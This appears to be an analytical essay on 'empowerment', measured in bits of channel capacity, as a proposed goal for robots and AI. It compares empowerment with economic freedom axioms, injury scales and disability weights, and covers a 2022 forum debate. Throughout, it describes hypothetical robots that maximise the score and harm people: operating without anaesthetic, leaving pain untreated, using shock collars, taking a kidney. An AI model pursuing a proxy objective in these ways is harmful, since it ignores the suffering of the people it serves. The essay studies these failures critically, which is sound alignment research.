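The person's own mistakes are harder to forecast, and many ordinary safeguards exist because of them. In an online discussion in November 2022, a critic of empowerment as a goal for AI pointed out that people often give up options for the sake of safety. They fence off stairs, although the fence stops them from jumping down, restrict the sale of some dangerous drugs, and design electrical sockets to make live wires hard to touch. The critic thought removing all such restrictions would probably make the world much worse.

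A defender replied that the critic had looked only at the short term, and that these are all trade-offs within empowerment. Death and disability take away far more options than a fence does, and since addiction is also disempowering, committing in advance to avoid a drug can leave a person more empowered overall.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum essay from the same year, argues that almost any goal, pursued over a long enough time, requires the same things, such as health, knowledge and wealth. If so, an AI could empower people without needing a detailed model of human values. Someone about to die has almost no empowerment, so the goal of empowering people includes protecting their lives.

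The critic answered that the defence needs a model of human irrationality, because perfectly rational people wouldn't make simple, avoidable mistakes and so wouldn't need a fence to protect them from themselves. Modelling irrationality is difficult and perhaps not a well-defined problem, and the critic thought it contained most of the difficulty of aligning AI with human interests. The defender thought such a model unnecessary, and gave the example of a child who doesn't understand what the fence is for. The AI should use its own, better model of the world to predict that the child could die or be disabled, and put up the fence.

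The definition of channel capacity supports the critic's objection. Capacity is a maximum, and removing an action can never raise it, because a person can always leave that action unused. A ban on a drug therefore can't increase the empowerment of someone who could decline it, however far ahead the robot looks. A fence can increase empowerment, but only by preventing accidental falls. Knowing that a child would die at the bottom of the stairs isn't enough for the robot to calculate this benefit, since the capacity calculation assumes that the child could use every safe route perfectly.

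The AI needs to estimate the chance that the child will go over the edge by mistake. If it puts that chance at 5%, the mistake works like a slip, and the fence raises the score for position from 4.41 to 4.64 bits. The defender is right that the AI shouldn't rely on the child's understanding of stairs, but the 5% is still a model of human error, though a crude one.

The essay nearly concedes this point. It notes that some fairly short string of characters, typed into the internet today, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that wealth as yours, even though you can't feasibly find the string. The essay's preferred solution is to count only the states an agent could realistically reach, given the limits of its thinking. Applying this to a toddler requires modelling what toddlers can't work out.

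Another objection, from a commenter, is that an AI devoted to empowerment would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. The solution suggested in reply is to match the AI's discount rate, which sets how much less it values the distant future, to people's own. According to the reply, the rate shouldn't be too high, because the case for empowerment is strongest in the long run. But changing the discount rate changes the horizon, and a short horizon makes the robot careless about risk, while a long one makes it count brief confinement as almost no loss.

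Some measures of power account for human mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham expect a robot guided by theirs to hand over something dangerous only if it believes the person most probably won't be harmed. Any such robot must still estimate how often a particular person errs. For a toddler with a 5% chance of going over the edge, the fence at the top of the stairs adds 0.23 bits of empowerment. For a parent who would make that mistake one time in a thousand, it removes about 0.05 bits, so a robot that used the toddler's error rate for the whole household would fence off the stairs for the parents too.

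## Pain and other harms that leave capacity unchanged

Unlike most of the harms so far, constant pain doesn't lower the example person's empowerment under any choice of horizon, actions and senses, as long as the person can still move and sense as well as before. Someone in agony then has the same score as someone in comfort, so a robot that maximises human empowerment has no reason to prefer one to the other. Adding the missing sense to the human model solves the problem of unprotected hands but not this one.

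### Pain that carries no information

Suppose the model includes a pain sensor with reading $P$, alongside the reading $S$ of position and hand settings. The information that both readings carry about the person's actions splits into two parts:

$$I(A;S,P) = I(A;S) + I(A;P \mid S)$$

The last term is the information that the pain, $P$, gives about the actions to someone who already knows $S$. If the pain is constant, $P$ has the same value whatever the person does, so the term is zero. A person with 1,600 outcomes, all of them painful, has 10.64 bits. If a robot relieves the pain, the person has 1,600 comfortable outcomes and still has 10.64 bits.

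Pain that comes and goes at random doesn't change the score either. If the pain is present half the time, the uncertainty about the final reading, $H(S,P)$, rises by 1 bit to 11.64 bits. But knowing the person's actions doesn't help predict the pain, so $H(S,P \mid A)$ also rises, from 0 to 1 bit, and the difference is still 10.64 bits.

Mutual information is never negative, so adding a pain sensor can raise the empowerment score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Modeling pain in more detail therefore doesn't make it count as a loss. This also holds in a noisy world, because channel capacity depends only on the probabilities that link actions to sensor readings. Adding agony to every reading would be horrible for the person but wouldn't change those probabilities.

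### Pain that the person controls

Pain can even raise the score if the person can switch it on and off. Suppose the example person has a wound under one arm that hurts only when they press the arm against their side, which they can do in any cell and with any hand settings. Each of the 1,600 outcomes then has a painful and a painless version. That makes 3,200 outcomes, or 11.64 bits, so the wound adds 1 bit.

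Pain that is either on or off can add at most one bit to a person's empowerment. If pressing a wound hurts only half the time, it adds 0.32 bits. Pain with more levels can add more. A wound that the person could make hurt in nine distinguishable degrees, counting no pain as one of them, would add 3.17 bits, which is more than a hand adds. Ji and colleagues left health out of their game agent's measure to avoid rewarding this kind of control.

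Healing the wound would lower the score by 1 bit, so the robot has a reason to leave it alone. The designer can remove this incentive by including the feeling of the arm against the side in the outcomes. The person can then tell whether they are pressing, with or without a wound, so there are 3,200 outcomes in both cases. But healing the wound then adds zero bits to the score, so the robot still has no reason to do it.

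Pain can also control a person as effectively as a locked door. Suppose the robot fits the example person with a collar that gives a painful shock in every cell except one. The person will probably stay in that cell, but they could still walk to the other 24, so the collar doesn't reduce their empowerment. Locking them in the same cell would reduce it by 4.64 bits.

| Situation of the example person | Empowerment |
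|---|---|
| Comfortable throughout | 10.64 bits |
| In agony throughout | 10.64 bits |
| In agony at random, half the time | 10.64 bits |
| Shocked in every cell except one | 10.64 bits |
| Locked in that cell | 6.00 bits |
| Wound that hurts when pressed | 11.64 bits |
| Under anaesthetic throughout | 0 bits |

The last row would be a problem in an operating theatre. If an operation lasts the whole horizon, a patient who is awake but paralysed scores zero, the same as a patient under anaesthetic. Suppose instead that the robot looks 100 steps ahead, the operation takes 10, and straps hold the patient still. The patient has the same options afterwards whether or not they were awake. An anaesthetic with a one-in-100,000 risk of death would lower the score by about 0.0002 bits, so a robot surgeon that maximises the score would operate without it.

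### Scars, humiliation and spare organs

The same test works for other harms. If a harm leaves the person's actions available and their results equally easy to tell apart, the person loses zero bits of empowerment. A facial scar is one example. The person may see it in every mirror, but it is there whatever they do, so it doesn't make the results of their actions harder to tell apart.

Humiliation can also leave the score unchanged. Suppose a household robot shows visitors a video of its owner in the bath. The owner can still reach every cell and set both hands, so the score stays at 10.64 bits. A model that includes other people might show some loss, for example if the visitors were colleagues who stopped cooperating afterwards, but it would show no such loss if only the robot ever mocked the owner.

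Asimov's robots had a much broader notion of harm. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as harm under the First Law, so it tells people whatever they want to hear, and the lies end up hurting everyone involved. A robot that maximises empowerment wouldn't lie to spare people's feelings, but only because it gives feelings no value.

Some serious injuries also leave a person's abilities intact. If a robot removed a healthy kidney from a sleeping person, the person could do everything they did before once the wound had healed. The robot would predict a loss only if it forecast far enough ahead to include the chance of the other kidney failing. If it gave the kidney to someone who would otherwise die and added up both people's empowerment scores, it would count the theft as a large gain, whereas a rule against injuring people would forbid it outright.

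### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists found the same indifference in their own attempts to measure freedom. In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare sets of options by the freedom they offer. Write $A \succsim B$ if set $A$ offers at least as much freedom as set $B$, $A \succ B$ if it offers more, and $A \sim B$ if they offer the same. The ranking must be transitive, so if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$. They proposed three axioms:

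1. **Indifference between no-choice situations.** If a person has only one option, it doesn't matter which: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for all $x$ and $y$.
2. **Strict monotonicity.** Two options are better than one: $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$ whenever $x$ and $y$ differ.
3. **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they compare: $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$, for any $x$ in neither set.

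Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets by the number of options in them.

To see why, let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be four different options. By the first axiom, $\{a\} \sim \{c\}$, and by independence we can add $b$ to both sides, so $\{a,b\} \sim \{b,c\}$. In the same way, $\{b\} \sim \{d\}$, and adding $c$ gives $\{b,c\} \sim \{c,d\}$. Therefore $\{a,b\} \sim \{c,d\}$. Replacing one option at a time in this way shows that all sets of the same size rank equally. The second axiom and independence together imply that adding an option always improves a set, so a larger set always ranks above a smaller one.

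Let $a$ be standing at the window in comfort and $b$ be standing at the door in comfort. Let $c$ and $d$ be standing in the same two places, but in agony. The axioms make the pair $\{a, b\}$ equal to the pair $\{c, d\}$.

When actions always work as intended, empowerment gives the same ranking, because $\log_2 N$ rises whenever $N$ does. It also satisfies each axiom, although Salge and Polani didn't start from them. A single outcome gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits whatever it is, two outcomes give 1 bit, and adding one outcome to both sets never changes which set is larger.

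Pain is a counterexample to the first axiom, at least if the ranking is supposed to show how badly off people are. When the example person is locked in one cell with both hands fixed, they have one possible outcome whether or not they are in agony. The first axiom therefore ranks the two situations as equal, though the person is clearly worse off in agony. The equal ranking comes from this axiom alone, because the other two never compare one single option with another.

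Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, reached a similar conclusion by weakening the other two axioms. If an extra option may leave freedom unchanged instead of always increasing it, only two rankings remain, one that counts options and one that treats all sets as equal. If independence also applies only when adding options, not when removing them, the remaining rankings count options only up to some limit. All of these rankings still treat comfort and agony alike.

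Pattanaik and Xu wanted to measure freedom, not harm. Someone with only one option has no choice to make, however pleasant or unpleasant that option is. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* defends the similar principle that a set with only one option offers no intrinsically good freedom of choice. The axiom causes problems when a designer uses the resulting ranking in place of a rule against harming people.

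### Dreadful options and excellent ones

Some economists rejected the axiom even for freedom. Amartya Sen objected that if freedom is measured by counting options, someone choosing among three dreadful options is as free as someone choosing among three excellent ones. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) extended the point to people with only one option. She argued that an option guaranteeing good nutrition and basic liberties shouldn't count the same as one that means starvation and severe restrictions.

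Sen argued in *Freedom of Choice* (1987), before Pattanaik and Xu published their theorem, that freedom should be judged by what people can actually do or be, such as being well nourished or avoiding an early death. Someone has to weigh these abilities against each other, and Sen thought that value judgement was unavoidable.

He didn't want to measure happiness instead of empowerment. A disabled person who can't move around freely may have come to terms with it and be content, so a measure of happiness would miss their loss of freedom, which empowerment captures very well. A robot designed only to reduce pain and increase pleasure could keep someone sedated and happy in a single room.

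One repair is to give each option a positive weight and add up the weights. Klemisch-Ahlert showed that such a ranking still satisfies strict monotonicity and independence, and gives up only the indifference between single options. If painful outcomes count half, the example person in constant agony has a total weight of 800 instead of 1,600. Taking the logarithm as before gives 9.64 bits, 1 bit less than without the agony. But without the indifference between single options, the axioms settle only the cases in which one set contains the other, so somebody has to choose the weights.

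The result also depends on which senses the model includes. Suppose that painful outcomes count half and the person has the wound under the arm. If the model leaves out the feeling of the arm against the side, the wound adds 1,600 painful outcomes worth 800, and the score still rises by 0.58 bits. If the model includes that feeling, the total weight is 2,400 with the wound and 3,200 without it. Healing the wound then raises the score by 0.42 bits, which gives the robot a reason to do it.

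Foster describes a way to rank sets of options without exact weights. It starts from a list of preferences the person might turn out to have. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference on the list. To rank comfort above agony, a designer only has to assume that every preference on the list favors being at the window without pain over being there in pain, and likewise for every other outcome. The designer doesn't need to know whether the person would rather be at the window or at the door.

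Under this ranking, adding a painful option also doesn't increase a person's freedom if the option is worse under every preference than what they already have, because their best option stays the same.

The ranking depends on which preferences are on the list. If the list contains every logically possible preference, including a preference for agony over comfort, one set of options is sure to offer at least as much freedom as another only if it contains all of the other set's options. One way to complete that ranking, which Foster attributes to Kenneth Arrow, is to assign a probability to each preference. When all preferences are equally likely, this method can give the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's counting. A robot that counts outcomes therefore behaves as if its owner were just as likely to want agony as comfort.

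### How much pain interferes with action

A defender of empowerment can reply that severe pain in real life does reduce capacity, unlike the pain in these examples. It slows people down, makes them guard the sore part and breaks their concentration. A realistic human model would include these effects, so the empowerment score would fall.

If pain slowed a person down, their score would fall, but by less than one might hope. Suppose the example person's pain is bad enough that they take only two steps in the time they used to take three. Their score falls by 0.94 bits to 9.70, the same as with a two-step horizon. Losing a thumb lowers it by 1.42 bits, so a robot that could prevent only one of the two would save the thumb. If the pain then doubled without slowing the person further, the score wouldn't change.

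An empowerment score based on channel capacity could at most reflect how much pain interferes with what a person can do, not the pain itself. Doctors often record the two separately. The Brief Pain Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, has separate questions about how bad the pain is and how much it interferes with activities such as walking and work. The score would miss the pain of people who carry on despite it, and they may be the ones who complain least.

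Treating pain can also limit what a person can do. If a painkiller ended the pain but made the example person so drowsy that they took only one step, the score would fall from 9.70 to 8.32 bits. The robot would withhold the drug, although many patients would accept an afternoon of drowsiness to stop the pain.

A long horizon helps in some cases. Pain often comes from damage that will get worse, so a robot that looks far enough ahead has a reason to treat an infected wound before the person loses an arm. It also has a reason to preserve the ability to feel pain, since people who can't feel a hot stove are more likely to burn their hands. But once the damage has healed, or if doctors can't do anything more about it, the robot has no reason to relieve the remaining pain.

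### Hurting and harming

Another reply is that pain and harm differ, so a replacement for a harm rule needn't cover all pain. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests. He classed a stubbed toe or a moment of embarrassment as a hurt because, though unpleasant, it usually doesn't set back any interest. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, held that harming people means reducing their prospects and possibilities, which is close to what human empowerment measures.

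Defining pain as a hurt rather than a harm works for stubbed toes but is much less convincing for years of agony. Feinberg accepted that intense or lasting pain can be a harm, because it interferes with a person's other interests. The definition also doesn't settle what a robot may do. A robot shouldn't prick someone with a pin even if that is merely a hurt, so the prohibition needs a basis other than the empowerment score.

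### The dispute between Cannell and Byrnes

In 2022, members of an internet forum debated whether people want anything beyond empowerment. Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued there that most human motives, including curiosity, fun and the drive for status, serve empowerment because evolution favoured animals that kept their options open. He saw sex and reproduction as the main exceptions. The argument was part of his case that an AI could do without a detailed model of human values.

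Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, pointed out that this could mean either that people want empowerment and pursue fun and status to get it, or that evolution gave people separate desires for fun and status because those desires tended to empower their ancestors. Byrnes accepted only the second reading. In the discussion below Cannell's essay, he wrote that people want to have fun and not suffer "as an end in itself", so an AI that pursued only their empowerment would have different goals for them than they have for themselves. Cannell mostly agreed with the second reading, reasoning that a brain can only approximate empowerment.

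Pain can be a good guide to lost capacity on average, but it fails as one whenever it outlasts the injury. The person still wants the pain to stop, whether or not that would give them more options.

Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, shared the worry that an AI devoted to empowerment would never want people to spend what they had accumulated. He feared it might even change people so that they no longer wanted to spend it on things they now value for their own sake, such as friendship and beauty. For example, it could replace trust between friends with automatic contracts that coordinate people better, and remove the feelings that went with friendship.

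Cannell answered that an AI could aim to make people as empowered as possible by a fixed date, such as 2048, and give no weight to how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that a fixed date would avoid this particular problem. But the AI would still have little reason to relieve someone's pain now, because pain before 2048 would count only if it left the person with fewer options in 2048.

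Cannell proposed that the AI learn people's short-term values and use empowerment only for the long term. He thought short-term values were much easier to model, which he gave as the reason for the "almost" in his title. Relief from pain would presumably belong to the learned part. This design is reasonable, but it no longer relies on empowerment alone to protect people from harm. Byrnes suspected that if the learned part were good enough, the empowerment part would become unnecessary or harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish would give them more power anyway, as a means to that end.

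Cannell himself conceded in the same forum thread that an AI devoted to human empowerment would try to keep people alive and wealthy but might give their suffering less weight than we would like. He was undecided between this approach and copying human empathy more directly, which he thought would be harder to specify.

Other commenters worried about people who want to die. An AI that maximised their empowerment would keep them alive for as long as it could, even if they felt steadily worse. Cannell thought that preventing suicide was the right result, because nearly everyone who wants to die would prefer a way to end their suffering without dying, if one existed and they believed it would work. He may well be right about that preference, but ending their suffering increases their empowerment only if it also lets them do more. An AI that maximised only their empowerment could therefore keep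 them alive and leave them in pain.

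## Where severity scales and bits rank harms differently

Doctors, epidemiologists and robot engineers already have severity scales, which rank injuries or health states by how bad they are. They built these scales for different purposes, so the rankings sometimes differ from one another and from the ranking given by the example person's score in bits.

### Threat to life, lost health and the onset of pain

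The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades an injury mainly by its threat to life. The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine first published it in 1969. Experts set the grades by consensus, from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). A bruise is a 1 and a simple fracture of the shin bone is a 2. An open fracture of the upper arm and the loss of a hand are usually a 3, and a severed aorta is a 6. The grades only rank injuries, so a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2.

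For patients with several injuries, doctors take the worst grade in each of six body regions, square the three highest and add the squares. Losing one hand scores 3² = 9, and losing both also scores 9, because both arms belong to the same region. The scale leaves out pain that doesn't come from an injury, and it isn't designed to measure how well people can live with an injury.

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. Its disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, estimated 235 of them from surveys of about 61,000 people. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. If nearly everyone agrees, the two states must be far apart, and if respondents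 split evenly, the states must be about equally bad. The statistical model expresses this as

$$P(i \text{ healthier than } j) = \Phi(v_i - v_j)$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the healthiness of the two states and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An even split means a gap of 0, and 84% agreement means a gap of 1.

These answers show how far apart the health states are, but not how far they are from death. For that, the researchers also asked people to compare health programmes, such as one that saves lives and one that prevents a larger number of non-fatal illnesses. In the newer European surveys, many people seemed to answer this question at random, so Salomon and colleagues relied on an earlier web survey whose participants had selected themselves. The order of the weights is therefore better established than their distance from death. Some of the entries are surprising:

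| Health state | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Loss of one or more fingers, not the thumb | 0.005 |
| Open wound | 0.006 |
| Loss of a thumb | 0.011 |
| Loss of one arm, with treatment | 0.039 |
| Loss of one arm, without treatment | 0.118 |
| Burn on less than 20% of the body, short term | 0.141 |
| Most severe low back pain, without leg pain | 0.372 |
| Loss of both arms, without treatment | 0.383 |
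| Migraine | 0.441 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, without treatment | 0.732 |

The weights leave out restraint because Salomon and colleagues set out to measure lost health, not lost welfare in general. They also reflect the opinions of the general public, most of whom have never had the condition being rated. *Burn Patient Perspectives on Disability Weights*, a review, criticizes the burn weights for this and found no studies that had directly asked burn patients about them.

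Robot engineers use limits on force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets them for 29 places on the body. A robot may squeeze a hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and may briefly hit it with up to twice that force. The limit for squeezing the face is 65 newtons. DGUV (2019), the German Social Accident Insurance, says that force limits apply to blunt surfaces and pressure limits to semi-sharp ones. According to slides by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, the limits mark the onset of pain.

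The evidence for these limits is uneven. The pressure limits come from a study of 100 people, but *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that they apply only when a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body. The force limits were estimates from older literature. Fraunhofer IFF has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device, and proposed new limits for all 29 places on the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates ISO/TS 15066, which will probably become a separate standard later, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

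A contact limit is a threshold, so it doesn't rank the harms above it. A robot that bruises a hand and one that crushes it have both exceeded the limit.

### The example person on all three scales

The next table compares these scales with the example person's losses. Injuries and pain last for the whole horizon. Handcuffs and confinement last three steps in the first column of bits and 10 of 100 steps in the second. The disability weights come from the nearest entries: an untreated lost arm for a hand, a long-term shin or ankle fracture for the leg, the most severe back pain for constant pain, and an open wound for a small cut.

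| Harm | Bits, 3 steps | Bits, 100 steps | Abbreviated Injury Scale | Disability weight | Contact limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from an untreatable injury | 10.64 | 20.30 | 6 | 1 | Exceeded |
| Both hands lost | 6.00 | 6.00 | 3 | 0.383 | Exceeded |
| One hand lost | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.118 | Exceeded |
| Leg injury, a third of normal speed | 2.32 | 3.17 | 2 | 0.055 | Exceeded |
| Handcuffs | 6.00 | 0 | None | None | Not covered |
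| Confinement to one cell | 4.64 | 0.30 | None | None | Not covered |
| 10% risk of death | 1.06 | 2.03 | None | None | Not covered |
| Constant severe pain | 0 | 0 | None | 0.372 | Not covered |
| Bruise or small cut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.006 | Exceeded |

With a three-step horizon, being briefly handcuffed removes twice as many bits of empowerment as permanently losing a hand. With a 100-step horizon, losing a hand removes ten times as many bits as brief confinement, and brief handcuffing removes none. The ranking of the hand and leg injuries also reverses. With the leg injury, the person moves at a third of normal speed, so they can take 33 steps instead of 100 and reach 2,245 cells instead of 20,201. This is a loss of 3.17 bits, slightly more than for the hand.

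Survey respondents rated the most severe back pain about as badly as losing both arms without treatment. Measured in bits of empowerment lost, that pain ranks the same as a small cut.

### Chance and the logarithm

The logarithm can't reverse the order of two harms that are both sure to happen, but it can change how the robot ranks a sure harm against a risk.

Suppose the robot can save the example person's hand only by exposing them to some risk of death. With a three-step horizon, it accepts any risk below 3 ÷ 10.64, or 28%. If it counted outcomes without taking the logarithm, losing a hand would remove 1,400 of 1,600 outcomes, and it would accept a risk of almost 88%. The disability weights imply a limit of about 12% for an untreated arm and 4% for a treated one, if the disability would last as long as the life at stake. The logarithm therefore brings the robot closer to medical opinion,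 but the robot still accepts too high a risk of death.

The logarithm also changes how harms combine. For people with several conditions, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), the latest round of the Global Burden of Disease study, multiplies the shares of health that each condition leaves. If the weights are $a$ and $b$, the person keeps a share $(1-a)(1-b)$ of full health. In empowerment, the numbers of outcomes also multiply when abilities are independent, but empowerment takes the logarithm of the product, while the burden study uses the remaining share itself.

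Disability weights count an injury for less when the person is already ill. Losing an arm adds 0.118 to a healthy person's disability weight. Someone with the most severe back pain has only 0.628 of full health left, so the same loss adds 0.074. A robot that used disability weights to decide whose arm to save would therefore favour the healthy person. Measured in bits, the hand is worth 3 to both of them, which seems fairer.

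### The second hand

The multiplication rule also assumes that losing one arm doesn't make the other more valuable. For the loss of both arms without treatment, it would give a combined weight of 0.222, but the survey weight is 0.383. Losing the first arm adds 0.118 to the survey weight, and losing the second adds 0.265, more than twice as much.

In the example person's standard human model, losing each hand reduces empowerment by 3 bits. If either hand can work the same remote control, and the person senses only their position and the control, losing the first hand doesn't reduce empowerment and losing the second reduces it by 3 bits. Public opinion falls between these extremes, presumably because one hand can do many but not all of the jobs that two can. The weights for vision loss are closer to the remote control version. Losing distance vision in one eye has a weight of 0.017, and blindness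 has a weight of 0.187, eleven times as much.

A robot with the standard model would therefore protect a first hand too much relative to a second. One with the remote-control model would accept the loss of the first hand for any gain, however small. The choice of model affects the order of harms as well as their size, because it determines whether losing a hand ranks above or below the leg injury.

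### Where the horizon ends

Restraint ranks lower when the robot looks further ahead, because more time remains after release. Ten steps of confinement remove 7.79 bits at a horizon of ten steps. At 14 steps the loss is 3.36 bits, still more than for a lost hand, and at 15 steps it is 2.98 bits, just less. Ten steps in handcuffs remove 6 bits at a horizon of ten steps and none at eleven, because one free step is enough to put both hands in any setting.

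Disability weights have no such cliff because they measure severity separately from duration. Salomon and colleagues asked some respondents to imagine that the two conditions they were comparing lasted a week, and others that both lasted for the rest of the person's life. The results correlated at 0.981 across the 108 states that appeared in both versions of the survey. When two conditions last equally long, people's judgments of how bad they are seem to depend little on the duration.

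To estimate the years of healthy life lost to disability, researchers then multiply the weight by the time people spend in the condition. Living without a thumb for 40 years counts as 0.011 × 40 = 0.44 years lost, about the same as a full year of migraine.

Adding up short-horizon scores over time would do much the same for empowerment. With a three-step horizon and no discounting, ten steps in handcuffs remove 48 bits in total. A lost hand removes 3 bits at every step, so its total reaches 48 after 16 steps and keeps growing. The lost hand then ranks as the worse harm, as most people would expect.

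### Harms that heal

Injuries that heal cause a similar problem. Suppose the example person loses the use of one hand for ten steps and then recovers completely. With a three-step horizon, the robot calculates a loss of 3 bits, the same as for an amputation. With a 100-step horizon, it calculates no loss, because the hand recovers before the horizon ends. If the leg injury healed after ten steps, the 100-step loss would fall from 3.17 to 0.21 bits.

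Neither robot can distinguish all three cases of a healthy hand, a temporarily useless hand and a missing hand. A designer could choose a horizon that ends just before a broken wrist heals, but a sprain would heal earlier and a broken hip much later.

The Global Burden of Disease study gives the same injury separate short-term and long-term weights. A broken hip has a short-term weight of 0.258 and a long-term weight of 0.058 with treatment or 0.402 without it. The weight for a severe chest injury falls from 0.369 to 0.047. The weight for a burn on less than 20% of the body starts at 0.141, which is above the weight for an untreated lost arm, and falls to 0.016.

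The Abbreviated Injury Scale instead grades the injury itself, so the grade stays the same whether surgery succeeds or a fracture heals badly. This is sensible for comparing hospitals' results for patients with similar injuries, but it is a serious gap for a robot choosing between two accidents. An open fracture of the upper arm and an amputated hand can get the same grade, even though only the fracture can heal.

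### Bruises, small burns and a gentle grip

A bruise that doesn't hamper movement reduces empowerment by zero bits, no matter where the horizon ends. The same goes for a small burn on the forearm. The contact limits exist to prevent these harms, which are far more likely than a lost hand in everyday work with robots.

In a thought experiment in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, a robot must either scratch one person or let someone destroy all the peaceful robots on Earth. Salge and Polani expect a robot that maximises human empowerment over a long horizon to choose the scratch, since people would miss the robots' help. It would, but it would also scratch someone to hand them a cup a moment sooner, if that gave them slightly more options. A scratch that doesn't limit what a person can do reduces their empowerment by zero bits, so the robot has nothing to weigh against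 the gain.

Bits and contact limits sometimes rank harms in opposite order. Suppose a robot arm pins the example person's hand to a table with a steady 50 newtons, well below the limit for squeezing. The hand can't change its setting, so the person loses 3 bits over three steps. Now suppose the arm knocks the hand with 300 newtons, above the limit for a brief knock. This leaves a bruise but no loss of movement, so the person loses zero bits. A robot that counted only bits would avoid pinning the hand but be indifferent to the knock, even though only the knock exceeds a force limit.

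Both answers leave something out. People don't want a machine to hold them down, however gently, or to hit them. A robot could easily follow both rules, because a contact limit needs only a force sensor and a table of body parts.

### Agreement at the top

The rankings agree most about harms that destroy most of what a person can do. Death ranks as the most severe harm in bits, in disability weights and, if the injury is untreatable, on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Both bits and disability weights rank losing both hands as worse than losing one. Losing a thumb ranks as less severe than losing a hand in the example person's model, and less severe than losing an arm in the survey.

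The two measures also agree fairly well on paralysis. If a spinal injury took away the use of the example person's legs but spared their hands, they would lose the 4.64 bits of position, which is 44% of their three-step score. The disability weight for a spinal injury below the neck is 0.623 without treatment and 0.296 with it. An injury at the neck that also took away the use of both hands would leave one outcome and remove all 10.64 bits, the same as death. Survey respondents rated this injury as less severe than death, with a weight of 0.732 without treatment and 0.589 with it.

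Paralysis scores the same as death because the model includes so few human abilities. If it included speech, a paralysed person who could still say any one of 1,000 words would keep almost 10 bits of empowerment. The robot would then have a strong reason to keep that person alive, which it otherwise lacks.

### Fitting the model to the weights

A designer might try to remove the other disagreements by adjusting the horizon and the human model. This works surprisingly well for lost limbs. Suppose the person has their usual 8 settings for each hand, plus a remote control with 13 settings that either hand can work, and senses all of these. With a horizon of 164 steps they can reach 54,121 cells, and the total is

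$$\log_2(54{,}121 \times 8 \times 8 \times 13) = 25.42 \text{ bits}$$

Losing one hand removes 3 bits, or 0.118 of the total, which matches the disability weight for losing an arm without treatment. Losing both removes 3 + 3 + 3.70 = 9.70 bits, or 0.382 of the total, and the corresponding disability weight is 0.383. If a prosthesis restores four of a missing hand's eight settings, the loss falls to 1 bit, or 0.039 of the total, which matches the weight for losing an arm with treatment.

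This shows very little about hands, because the 13 settings, the 164 steps and the four restored settings were chosen only to produce the right answers. The same model gives a lost thumb a weight of 0.056 if five hand settings need the thumb, five times the survey's 0.011. The designer could fix this by deciding that the thumb matters for only one or two settings. With enough adjustable numbers, a human model can match almost any list of lost abilities.

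But no adjustment can rank pain that leaves capacity unchanged as worse than losing a hand, because such pain always removes zero bits of empowerment and losing a hand can't remove fewer. At best, a designer could make the two harms tie by leaving the hand out of the model, and the robot would then protect people from neither.

Real pain usually interferes with action, so the designer could include that interference. To match its weight of 0.372 in the fitted model, the most severe back pain would have to reduce empowerment by 9.46 bits, which means removing all but one in about 700 of the person's outcomes. Migraine would have to remove all but one in about 2,400. The survey also suggests that people care about more than the interference. A visible disfigurement of the middle grade has a weight of 0.067, which rises to 0.188 if it also itches or hurts. The weight of complete hearing loss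 rises from 0.215 to 0.316 with ringing in the ears. Part of each increase may reflect lost sleep and concentration, so these comparisons don't completely isolate the unpleasantness.

Severity weights also depend on how a harm is described and who rates it. When Salomon and colleagues added the effects of social isolation to the description of complete hearing loss, its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries*, a 2019 survey of 37,318 people, found weights that correlated highly with those of Salomon and colleagues but differed by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 health states. A robot's ranking therefore shouldn't have to match any one survey number by number. Agreeing with a survey about as closely as two countries agree with each other would be a good result.

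### A survey that could test it

An existing survey method could show how close a human model can get. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) used paired comparisons in an online survey of 3,994 people, and a similar survey could include harms that medicine leaves out. Participants might compare an hour in handcuffs with a burnt finger, or a night in a locked room with a broken wrist. Half could choose the healthier person, as in the existing surveys. The other half could choose which harm a robot should prevent, because people may think being locked up is terrible without thinking it is unhealthy.

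A separate team would build the human models without seeing the answers. It would measure what people with each condition can do, such as how fast they walk, which objects they can grip and how much they slow down during a migraine. The team could tune the horizon and the list of senses on half of the harms, but it would have to predict the order of the other half. Otherwise it could repeat the trick with the 13-setting remote control.

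The predictions can't be perfect, because people aren't consistent. When Salomon and colleagues showed 7,810 respondents the same pair twice, 71% gave the same answer both times. If the two answers were independent, the best possible model would predict no more than about 82% of individual choices. It would be fairer to compare the model with this ceiling than with 100%.

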